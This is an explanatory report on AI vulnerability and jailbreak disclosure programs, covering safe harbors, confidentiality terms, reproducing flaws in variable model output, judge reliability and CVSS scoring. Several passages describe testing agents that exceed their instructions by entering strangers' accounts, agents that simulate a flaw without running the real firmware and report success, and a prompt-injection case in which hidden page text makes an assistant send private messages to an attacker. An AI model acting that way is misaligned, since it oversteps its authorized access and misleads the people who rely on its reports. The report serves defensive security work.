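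A company's own terms can conflict with the safe harbor listed for its program. HackerOne's records marked Anthropic's unpaid disclosure program as covered by the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, but Anthropic's terms reserved the sole right to judge good faith, which HackerOne's standard rules out. When Anthropic moved researchers to its paid bounty in May 2026, the fields for both HackerOne safe harbors were blank in the new program's record. The blank fields don't prove that Anthropic rejected the safe harbors, so a cautious researcher would ask whether they apply before testing.

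### Which tests produce acceptable evidence

Suppose a researcher suspects that one Claude account can read another's files. Under Anthropic's rules, the researcher should open test accounts with an email address supplied by HackerOne and put their HackerOne username in a header on every request, which should help Anthropic tell the test from a real attack. The researcher could then put invented data in one account and try to read it from the other. If this works, they have demonstrated the flaw without touching a customer's data.

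Anthropic forbids researchers to exploit a vulnerability further than necessary to prove it exists, or to keep any data they collect. If they access someone's data by accident, they have to tell Anthropic in the report. OpenAI requires researchers who access data by accident to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

These rules protect customers, but they also limit what the researcher can prove. A tester who stops after one record may not know how many accounts the flaw exposes, and after deleting the record can't show it to anyone else. The report therefore has to include steps that the company can repeat. Anthropic pays nothing for reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the issue, and it may reject theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools. The researcher has to trust the company to investigate how far the flaw extends, because only the company can do so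 safely.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit testers to their own accounts, although OpenAI can authorize exceptions. Anthropic also forbids phishing its staff and excludes findings that depend on a compromised insider. Attackers use these methods, but few companies would want strangers to practice them on employees. As a result, bounty reports contain little evidence about some of the concerns that employees raise, such as how much damage someone with ordinary staff access could do.

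Researchers who break a testing rule can lose their reward or their legal protection, but the flaw they found still exists. If a company ignores a working exploit because of how it was found, its customers remain exposed.

### Testing agents that exceed their instructions

Unlike older automated scanners, a testing agent built on a language model can decide what to try next. If its operator asks it to show how serious a flaw is, and it finds a password in an exposed file, it might use the password to enter a stranger's account before the operator has read the first result. The rule that testers must stop once they have proved access works only if the agent follows it or someone is watching.

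HackerOne calls these agents "hackbots". Its *Welcome, Hackbots* introduced principles for their use, which are now part of its *Code of Conduct*. Agents may not operate fully autonomously and must follow each program's rules, and their operators are responsible for what they do. Human experts must also investigate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submitting it. This review should keep out false reports, but it happens too late to stop an agent from entering the wrong system during the test.

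pwnkit's own safeguards have a similar weakness. Its tool holds back a report that mentions an address outside the program's scope, but by then the agent may already have tested that address. The company also had to correct a scope filter that treated two ways of writing a computer's own address differently, accepting the one it should have rejected. Limits on speed are more useful because they apply while the agent is working. pwnkit's verifier sends two requests per second unless the program sets another limit.

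Few companies have clearly invited agents to test their systems. pwnkit searched the 590 policies for language about automation and classed 131 as banning it, 198 as discouraging it or urging caution, and 259 as not mentioning it. Only two explicitly allowed it. A keyword search will misclassify some policies, and pwnkit has a commercial interest in the subject, but permission is still far too rare for an operator to assume it.

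It is also unclear how a safe harbor applies when an agent exceeds its instructions. The disclose.io template covers "accidental, good-faith violations", and an operator could argue that the agent's intrusion was an accident. The company could reply that anyone who leaves such an agent unsupervised should expect this to happen. Operators would have a much stronger case if they had a complete log of the agent's actions, technical limits on which systems it could reach, and someone ready to stop it.

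### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. Researchers like them would benefit from the changes the paper proposes, but they have also seen how companies handle reports.

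Critics complain that invite-only programs require non-disclosure agreements, grade jailbreaks against rubrics that researchers can't see, and don't guarantee that anyone will act on a finding. The published terms largely support the complaint about confidentiality, though confidentiality rules vary a great deal between programs.

| Program | Open to | When a researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
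| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (2025 rules) | The public | When OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days |
| Anthropic bug bounty | The public | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | The agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
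| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program for Claude Fable 5 | The public | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic |

Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety program may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but little else. Anthropic may publish their submissions and keep using them indefinitely. It decides payments at its own discretion, using an "internal grading rubric". OpenAI's security bounty is more open. OpenAI initially rates most findings on a public scale and gives researchers a detailed explanation if it lowers a rating.

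Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its software bounty within three business days and to take appropriate steps to address any vulnerability it confirms, but the published terms of its jailbreak program contain no such commitment. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set the timetable for repairs themselves.

OpenAI has a public form for reporting model problems, and Anthropic and xAI accept jailbreak reports by email, so the claim that researchers have nowhere safe to report is a little too strong. But these channels may not be much use. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, but a company should want to answer a finding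 like this.

Companies have a serious argument for confidentiality, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak. Anthropic says it coordinates the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reasoning for full prompts and harmful outputs, but they object to agreements that also hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it. They are probably right. A statement that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the company blocked it in May might encourage attackers, but would reveal very little about how to succeed.

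The agreements can also hinder repairs at other companies. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn the second company. In its public disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages researchers to report shared vulnerabilities to every affected company and says it will never try to restrict such reports. But participants in its Model Safety program may not disclose jailbreaks outside the program without consent.

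Anthropic's public HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, is more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. They may be right, but Anthropic may also consider biological information more dangerous to release, and security researchers already have long experience of coordinated disclosure.

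### Deadlines and permission

Traditional coordinated disclosure sets a deadline, often a few months, which gives the company a reason to hurry. OpenAI's 90 days is only a target for granting permission, so the researcher still has to wait if OpenAI misses it. Anthropic sets no time limit in its bounty policy, though it aims to follow industry disclosure norms for flaws it finds in other organizations' software.

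Requiring a company's permission to publish is safer when a flaw proves difficult to fix, but it lets the company delay indefinitely, and some researchers won't accept that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's public disclosure of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning about what happens when vendors make legal threats or break good-faith commitments. A company that asks for permanent silence may have less control over a jailbreak's disclosure than one that agrees to a publication date.

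A fixed deadline also has a serious weakness for jailbreaks, because the attack may still work some of the time when the deadline arrives. Publishing the full prompt then could give a working method to people who want to build weapons.

It is probably best to apply different confidentiality rules to different parts of a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, alert all affected companies at once and manage the embargo. The company with the most to lose from publication would then no longer control its timing.

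## Reproducing a reported flaw when model output varies

A company that receives a report usually tries to repeat the attack. In ordinary software the same input normally gives the same result, so a failed repeat suggests that the report is wrong or incomplete. A language model, however, may leak a user's data on one attempt and not on the next, even if the tester changes nothing. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a report, and testers can learn little from a single success about how often the attack works.

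Even flaws in ordinary software are often hard to reproduce. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) had people follow published demonstrations of software flaws. Demonstrations written as code worked on the first try in 51.0% of cases, while those that required someone to interact with the software did so in 11.9%. Many of the others worked after further effort. Attacks on chatbots look more like the interactive kind, because much depends on what the tester typed and connected to the chatbot beforehand.

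### What a report has to record

| Item | What to record | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The full identifier and the mode, such as extended thinking | One product name can cover many versions |
| Product and access route | Website, app, programming interface or another company's product | Each route can add its own instructions and filters |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning level, language and region | These can change the output or the rules that apply |
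| Tools and memory | Connected accounts, permissions, saved memories and files | The attack may depend on them |
| Full conversation | Every message, planted text, tool action and reply, with the conversation's ID | Earlier messages affect later ones |
| Time | When each attempt took place, with the time zone | Engineers can find the logs and the version then running |
| Results | All attempts, all successes and the definition of a success | A lone screenshot hides the failures |

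AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel and location to fix a flaw. But most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by the research organization MITRE. Long forms discourage reporters, so FLARE-AI requires only six fields and makes session identifiers, reproduction steps and statistical evidence optional. For flaws in model behavior, it would probably be better to require the numbers of attempts and successes, since they take seconds to enter.

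Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers include the conversation's ID in their reports. The ID is one of the most useful items, and they can get it by typing "/id" into the chat. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much as a complete one, for example $3,000 instead of $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw. In a 2026 hacking event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked researchers to explain how they expected the system to behave. This helps because an assistant that summarizes a confidential file may be working correctly if the user has permission to open the file.

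*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) is a good example of thorough record-keeping. The study released logs of all 400 runs, its code, its server configuration and exact model identifiers. But only one of the four identifiers, for a Claude model, includes a date. A name like "gpt-4o-mini" may later refer to a different version, so the time of each attempt matters too.

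Reporters also have to check that the model did what its output describes. A chatbot asked to run a command can print convincing output without running anything, and Microsoft and OpenAI both exclude reports of such output. In its older security rules, OpenAI told anyone who claimed to have escaped its code sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the operating system, and showed what that output looks like inside the sandbox. Google requires reporters to verify their findings and describe the threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

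Companies that use AI agents to check reports face the same problem. *ReproBench* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce known flaws in device firmware. In 45.3% of runs, the agent simulated the flaw and never ran the real firmware. An agent's claim to have reproduced a flaw is weak evidence without proof that it attacked the actual product.

### Why an honest report can fail at the company

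A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each at random from a weighted list of candidates. A different choice early in a reply can lead to a refusal instead of a leak. If an attack works 30% of the time and an engineer tries it three times, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

Strict tests that suit ordinary software can reject genuine attacks on models. *AIFaultBench* (2026), a collection of real bugs in AI software, counted a bug as reproduced only if all three runs matched the report. This was reasonable because the researchers could fix the random seeds, the starting values that determine a program's random choices. But an attack on a chatbot that works 80% of the time would fail the same test in about 49% of cases. The researchers also lacked the hardware, software builds, data, credentials or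 other resources needed to reproduce 46 of 118 reports.

A company can also change a model, its hidden instructions or its filters without telling users. Longpre and colleagues note that users of online services often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. Microsoft pays only for flaws that can still be reproduced on the latest version, so a researcher whose attack stops working before Microsoft tests it may get nothing, even if users were exposed for weeks. If the report includes a conversation ID and a time, engineers can at least look up what happened.

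Whether a flaw can be reproduced also depends on the account. A company may have restricted a tester who sent many suspicious prompts, while an engineer's account may lack the saved memories or connected mailbox that the attack needs. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find flaws in mobile apps, ran each of 250 configurations twice. The agents succeeded on both attempts in 47 configurations and on only one attempt in another 30. Most of those 30 split results came from the agent's own work, but a few had outside causes, such as an AI provider's abuse policy blocking the agent partway through. The same kind of filter could stop an engineer who pastes in a researcher's prompt.

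Before closing a report as "not reproducible", a company should read the original logs, set up an account like the reporter's, use the recorded model version if it is still available, and make enough attempts to catch an attack that works only sometimes.

### What "at least 50% of the time" means

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least 50% of the time, but the announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. ITPro adds that issues must be "consistently reproducible", which sounds stricter than 50%. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* uses similar words for reports that can earn the maximum reward.

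The number of attempts makes a big difference. If an attack succeeds 8 times out of 10, the observed rate is 80%, but a less reliable attack could have had a lucky run. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval works fairly well for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

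(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

At this level of confidence, 16 successes in 20 attempts rule out a true rate below 50%, but 8 in 10 narrowly fail to do so. OpenAI could require the whole interval to lie above 50%, but this would be too demanding, because a researcher whose attack works 60% of the time would need about 100 attempts to meet that requirement.

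A simpler rule would require an observed success rate of at least 50% over a fixed number of attempts, perhaps 20. It would still accept some attacks whose true rate is below 50% and reject some whose true rate is above it. With 10 attempts, an attack whose true rate is 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding five or more times. If a researcher ran three batches of 10 and reported only the best one, that chance would rise to about 75%, so the report should include every attempt. An engineer who made 10 attempts with an attack whose true rate is 60% would see fewer than five successes about 17% of the time.

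The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) called for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a test. If a prompt had an independent 90% chance of working on each question, it would get all ten answers in about 35% of complete runs.

Researchers can repeat tests on hijacked agents fairly safely because they must own the accounts used as victims. When a flaw exposes strangers' data, OpenAI's rules require the researcher to stop testing, so they may have only one success to report. Demanding a success rate in that case would be unfair, and the 50% rule applies only to hijacked agents.

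### Why rare successes and repeated failures both matter

An attack can be dangerous even if its success rate is far below OpenAI's threshold. If it works 2% of the time, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. An attacker who can send a malicious email to 100 people for almost nothing may accept that most attempts fail.

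There is still a decent argument for the threshold. Engineers need to be able to trigger an attack to study it, and a program that paid for every one-off oddity would probably get more reports than it could handle. But the 50% rule is better for deciding what to pay for than for judging how dangerous an attack is. A company should still investigate an attack that steals email 2% of the time, and the severity rating should reflect how easily an attacker can try again.

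The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI system tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It succeeded on 56 in one round and 52 in another. If every flaw had been equally hard, it should have reproduced about 79 across the two rounds, but it reproduced only 63. A third round added one more, and further repeats added none. The system could reproduce some flaws nearly every time and others hardly ever.

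A 2% success rate for an attack on a chatbot might likewise mean that every account has a 2% risk on each attempt, or that 2% of accounts have a setting that makes the attack work every time. In the second case, a researcher who tried the attack 100 times on one account without that setting would see only failures, while an attacker who tried it once on each of 100 randomly chosen accounts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. Testers should therefore vary the accounts and settings as well as repeat the prompt.

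Repeated failure can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failures and no successes, the upper 95% bound is about 3%, so the 2% attack could easily still work. After 10 failures, the rule gives 30% (the exact figure is 26%), so even an attack that works one time in five can't be ruled out. The same limit applies when a company retests a flaw after repairing it.

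Repetition can also help companies assess reports written by AI scanners, whose findings can vary between scans. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, had language models scan the same code five times. Of the models' findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five scans, while nearly half of the other findings appeared only once. Snyk's scanner can miss flaws, so a finding it didn't report may still be correct.

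Discarding every finding that appears only once would be a mistake. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of an old version of Pillow, an image-handling library. A typical scan reported one of five known flaws, while the ten scans together reported four. A one-off finding needs to be checked against the code, which can show whether the flaw is real better than another scan can.

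### When the judge is also a model

Testers who run hundreds of attempts rarely read every reply. They often use another model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and its mistakes can badly distort the measured success rate.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight automated judges sort the same responses into four categories. One judge did not label any of 900 responses as compliant with the harmful request, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them. Agreement can be high when real successes are rare, because if a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, a judge that calls everything a refusal will be right 80% of the time and miss every successful attack. Bin Safi found that on the main sets of responses, the choice of judge could change the reported compliance rate by a factor of 22 to 25. Counting how often a judge uses each label easily reveals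 a label it never uses, but a judge that uses every label can still put them on the wrong responses.

A person has to read some of the replies to catch those mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labeled 618 responses without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. The annotator found 494 successful attacks, while the judge found 402, and they agreed on 342. By the annotator's standard, 85% of the successes the judge reported were real, but it missed 31% of the real ones. When the judge's five votes on a response were split, it agreed with the annotator no more often than chance. The researchers deliberately chose mostly hard cases, so these error rates are probably higher than usual. A second annotator might also have disagreed with the first.

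For 20 attempts, a person should read all the replies. For 2,000, the reviewer should read every reply the judge was unsure about, plus random samples of those it labeled "success" and "failure". Reading only the claimed successes would not reveal any that the judge missed. By the rule of three, a reviewer who finds no successes among 60 randomly chosen "failures" can conclude only that fewer than about 5% of the replies labeled "failure" were successes.

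With agents, it is better to judge what happened on the computer than what the agent wrote. *LITMUS* (2026) tested attacks that make agents take harmful actions, and compared automated judgments with human labels in 351 cases. Judgments based on the computer's actual state agreed with the human labels more closely than those based on text (0.960 against 0.918, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The difference is small, but checking the computer's state is still sensible. For example, if a report claims that an agent emailed a secret to an attacker, the tester should check the attacker's inbox.

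### Two apparent leaks between ChatGPT users

Repeated trials are less useful when someone sees what looks like a stranger's private data. The output may never recur, and a language model can produce a convincing fake medical record or business plan. Two reports to OpenAI show how difficult it is for someone outside the company to tell whether such data is real.

On May 29, 2025, a researcher told OpenAI that its transcription service was returning other people's chat responses. The researcher had uploaded audio files close to the 1,500-second limit and received unrelated text in several languages. The text looked like answers to real questions and included a financial analysis of an obscure Kazakh company. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web access, it replied that it didn't have the data, which seemed to show that the analysis had come from someone else's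 session.

After the researcher went public in July, OpenAI said that no other user's data was involved. It said a bug had removed the entire input because the audio produced too many tokens, so the model generated text from a blank query. OpenAI added that its text models do the same with an empty query, which outsiders could test. The researcher accepted the explanation, apologized, and noted that most of the company's supposed figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public filings. Outsiders haven't seen OpenAI's logs, but its explanation fits the evidence well. ChatGPT's output saying that it lacked the data proved nothing, because a model's statements about its training data are unreliable and it can make up figures without having real ones.

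The other report had nearly the opposite history. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) says ChatGPT showed him what appeared to be another person's medical data during ordinary use. By his account, Bugcrowd's records show that the report was first closed as "Not reproducible" and that a related report was marked as a duplicate. After he sent another report, OpenAI reopened the case and said that an internal review had validated an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The listing now shows P1 (the top priority), a $2,000 reward and the status "Resolved".

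The award is good evidence that OpenAI found a real fault, but weaker evidence that a patient's data leaked. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but later writes that OpenAI did not confirm this. He suggests that a cache (a store of recent work that the system reuses) may have mixed up two sessions, or that a document search may have failed to separate users' files. Both are plausible, but he had no access to OpenAI's systems and did not run controlled tests to compare the two explanations.

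Uzonyi argues that companies should check their own records before dismissing a report that contains specific, consistent personal data. He is right, but specific detail is only a reason to check, because the invented financial report in the transcription case was specific too. The following evidence distinguishes leaks from invented data much more reliably.

| Evidence | Points to a leak | Points to invented text | Main weakness |
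|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | The system supplied another account's data to the model | The model received a blank or cut-off input and no outside data | The logs may be incomplete |
| A unique planted string | A random code stored in one test account appears in another | Many attempts never produce the code | A rare leak may not recur during the test |
| Matching records | Several private details match one stored chat or file | No stored record fits, or the details contradict known facts | Public facts can match without any leak |

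The planted string is the only one of these that outsiders can produce without the company's help. A researcher testing with two accounts can use a code of 32 random hexadecimal characters as the invented data in the first. The chance of a model guessing the code is about one in 3 × 10³⁸, so a single appearance in the second account is enough to show that data crossed between the accounts, provided the researcher never entered the code there. This works for an attack that someone can trigger on purpose, but it would not have helped Uzonyi, who had no reason to expect a leak.

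When a researcher reports an accidental leak, OpenAI itself has to check whether the output matches a stored record. Its engineers can use the conversation ID to find the output, see what information the model received, and search for a record with the same private details. They should also check that the record existed before the output appeared and that the model couldn't have found the details on the web. The researcher doesn't need to keep the leaked data, and OpenAI could say whether it found a match without revealing whose record it was.

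## Rating severity and sorting large numbers of reports

After a company confirms a flaw, it rates the flaw's severity. The rating affects how soon engineers start on a fix and how much the researcher earns, so it often causes arguments. Earlier studies that Piao and colleagues summarize consistently found that severity disputes, slow replies and limited feedback frustrated bug hunters. In 2026, many programs also received more reports than their staff could read, because AI tools had made reports so easy to write.

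### Four ways to rate a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry association FIRST maintains, turns eight choices about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, four of the choices describe the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a victim has to do something. Another, called scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the faulty component to something under separate control. The last three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

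The bounty platform Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses, starts from a list of flaw types instead. Each type has a default priority, with P1 the most urgent. For example, "excessive agency" is P2. This flaw occurs when a language model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its developers intended, and an attacker can exploit this to get sensitive data. The list is quick to use, and researchers can predict the result. But an agent that can read a calendar and an agent that can move money start at the same priority, so someone still has to adjust the rating.

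Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity guide, partly so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss impact in the same terms. One of the three new categories, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. Microsoft's staff have some discretion in rating flaws, because they treat the guide's tables as guidelines and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

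Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until 2025, set rewards by combining an attack's impact with its probability, each rated high, medium or low. Impact depended on the potential harm and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on whether the victim was likely to notice. Google paid $1,337 for a report of a high-impact, low-probability attack, the same as for a low-impact, high-probability one. This is reasonable for deciding rewards, but a company might still want to fix the flaw behind the first attack sooner if the harm would be irreversible.

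Google moved AI reports into a separate program in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek reported that the program's rewards depend on the type of attack and the importance of the product, and that one panel reviews all the reports.

### Scoring one prompt injection

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the page, the assistant sends that person's private messages to the attacker. A researcher might describe the flaw with this CVSS 3.1 vector:

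AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N

The attack works over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L) and needs no privileges (PR:N), but it requires user action (UI:R). The scope is changed (S:C) because the messages belong to a separate service. The loss of confidentiality is high (C:H), and the attack does not alter data or interrupt the service (I:N and A:N).

Each choice has a fixed numerical value. High confidentiality loss is worth 0.56, and with the other two losses at zero, the formula for a changed scope gives:

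Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 3.99

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

Score = 1.08 × (3.99 + 2.84) ≈ 7.37, which rounds up to 7.4

The final 0.62 in the exploitability formula is the value for an attack that requires user action, and 0.85 is the value for an attack that doesn't. The table shows what happens when a rater changes only one choice.

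| Change to the vector | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | High |
| No user action needed (UI:N) | 8.6 | High |
| Scope unchanged (S:U) | 6.5 | Medium |
| High attack complexity (AC:H) | 6.1 | Medium |
| Low confidentiality loss (C:L) | 4.7 | Medium |

A vendor and a researcher could reasonably disagree about several of these. The vendor might rate the data loss as low because the assistant can retrieve only a few recent messages and the attacker can't choose which. The researcher might reply that one recent message could contain a password reset link. Their scores would differ by 2.7 points, and in a program that pays by rating, the lower score could cut the researcher's reward by more than half.

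Experienced raters disagree too. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares the values that HackerOne and NIST, the US standards agency, chose for the same flaws. They matched 79.5% of the time. For one flaw, HackerOne rated the confidentiality loss as low, while NIST rated it as high because the available information listed nothing that would limit the loss. A vendor that knows of such a limit should explain it to the researcher, who otherwise has good reason to assume the worst.

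User action is harder to rate for AI products. The person in the example asked for a summary, but summarizing pages is what the assistant is for, so the researcher could argue that the attack needs no action beyond normal use. Version 4.0 of CVSS helps a little by separating passive from active user interaction.

In May 2026 GitHub took a much stricter position. It told researchers that a user is generally responsible when content they chose to give an AI tool contains a prompt injection. Under that rule, GitHub might close a report like the one above, while CVSS would only reduce its score from 8.6 to 7.4. GitHub's position is fairly sensible for code, since people who download and run a stranger's program are taking a known risk. It is less convincing for summaries, since people often ask for one because they haven't read the page, so they can't have checked it for hidden instructions.

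The vector is probably the most useful part of a CVSS rating. If both sides write one down, they can see where they disagree, such as on the amount of data exposed, and look for evidence on that point. The labels "high" and "medium" alone don't show the source of the disagreement.

### What a CVSS score leaves out

CVSS has no field for a measured success rate. A rater can mark an attack that often fails as high complexity, which lowers the example's score to 6.1, but the score is the same whether the attack works 2% or 40% of the time.

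CVSS also handles an agent's permissions poorly. Stolen messages and unauthorized payments affect different parts of the vector, but the same assistant may have access to one customer's calendar and another's bank account. Customers can use optional CVSS adjustments to rescore a flaw for their own circumstances. A vendor that publishes one score for everyone has to assume a typical setup, which may not exist for agents.

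The score also does not reflect how many models an attack works on. A prompt that works on five companies' assistants gets the same score as one that works on a single assistant, although the first is much harder to contain.

CVSS gives stranger results for jailbreaks. If a model gives its user instructions for making a weapon, nobody's data has leaked, no records have changed and the service is still running. A literal rater would choose "none" for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives a score of zero. A rater could count the defeated safeguard as a loss of integrity, but that seems like a way to avoid an absurd result.

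Two projects are trying to fill these gaps. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a scoring project for AI agents called AIVSS. Its leader announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2026), an unofficial summary from that spring, the draft was still in community review and OWASP had not ratified a version 1.0. The draft's factors include whether a compromised agent can alter its own instructions or memory, and whether the flaw appears inconsistently, which makes it harder to detect. AIVSS may therefore treat inconsistency as a reason for concern, even though it can disqualify a report from payment under OpenAI's 50% rule.

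The other project is a common severity framework for jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed it on June 30, 2026, modeled it on CVSS, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). If the companies publish the framework and use it to decide rewards, it could address the complaint that invite-only programs grade jailbreaks against rubrics researchers can't see.

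Until one of these is finished, companies could keep using CVSS and record the missing facts next to the score: the number of attempts and successes, what the agent had permission to do, and which models the researcher tested. This would be better than adjusting the score by intuition, since others could check the facts.

### The rise in AI-assisted reports

A careful rating takes time, and companies had many more reports to rate in 2026. In April, HackerOne (2026) said that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. In November, *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reported that third-quarter volume was 22% higher than in the second quarter and 130% higher than a year earlier. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operations, expects volume to keep climbing.

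Many of the extra reports seem to be worth reading. HackerOne said that it had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable and that this rate had held steady. If so, the number of real flaws reported grew by roughly 76% as well. HackerOne published the figure while announcing a validation service, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the real flaws, but other evidence also suggests that AI tools find them. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in its September update, after it began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April.

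Maintainers were already receiving AI-generated reports in January, although Lee describes that month as part of a "human-only submission era" and dates the change to February, when more capable models arrived. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, and its security team could not cope with the low-quality ones (Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026)). In January the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, also decided to end their bounty, and lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg said he wanted to "reduce the noise". They had received seven AI-generated submissions in sixteen hours (ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026)).

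Bounty platforms for crypto projects report similar growth, though their figures may not apply to AI companies. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that one platform, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Another, Immunefi, said its submissions rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026.

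Open-source projects have had some of the worst problems. Anyone can download their code, so many people run similar AI scanners on it and report the same bugs. Lee says HackerOne programs covering open-source code have had higher submission rates and more duplicates. TYPO3, which makes website management software, ended its bounty after spending the year's budget. TYPO3 (2026) also mentioned the number of duplicates and AI-assisted reports, many of them about flaws of low or medium severity. A company that keeps its models and servers private should get fewer duplicates of this kind, but outsiders can still run automated tools on its public products.

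### How programs have responded

As a first step, Google began in March 2026 to require higher-quality proof for some reports about its open-source software, such as a reproduction in its own testing system. The Google statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) is about proof, although the headline reads like a ban on AI.

That wasn't enough, and Google froze part of its open-source bug bounty. The rules page now reads, "as of October 1, 2026, we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google said on X that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the "vast majority" were not valid. It did not publish the number of reports or say how it had identified them as automated.

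The freeze covers only flaws in the code of Google's open-source projects, such as the programming language Go. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain behind those projects, may accept some flaws through its cloud program, and will process reports submitted before October. Google promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) gives that year as the end of the freeze.

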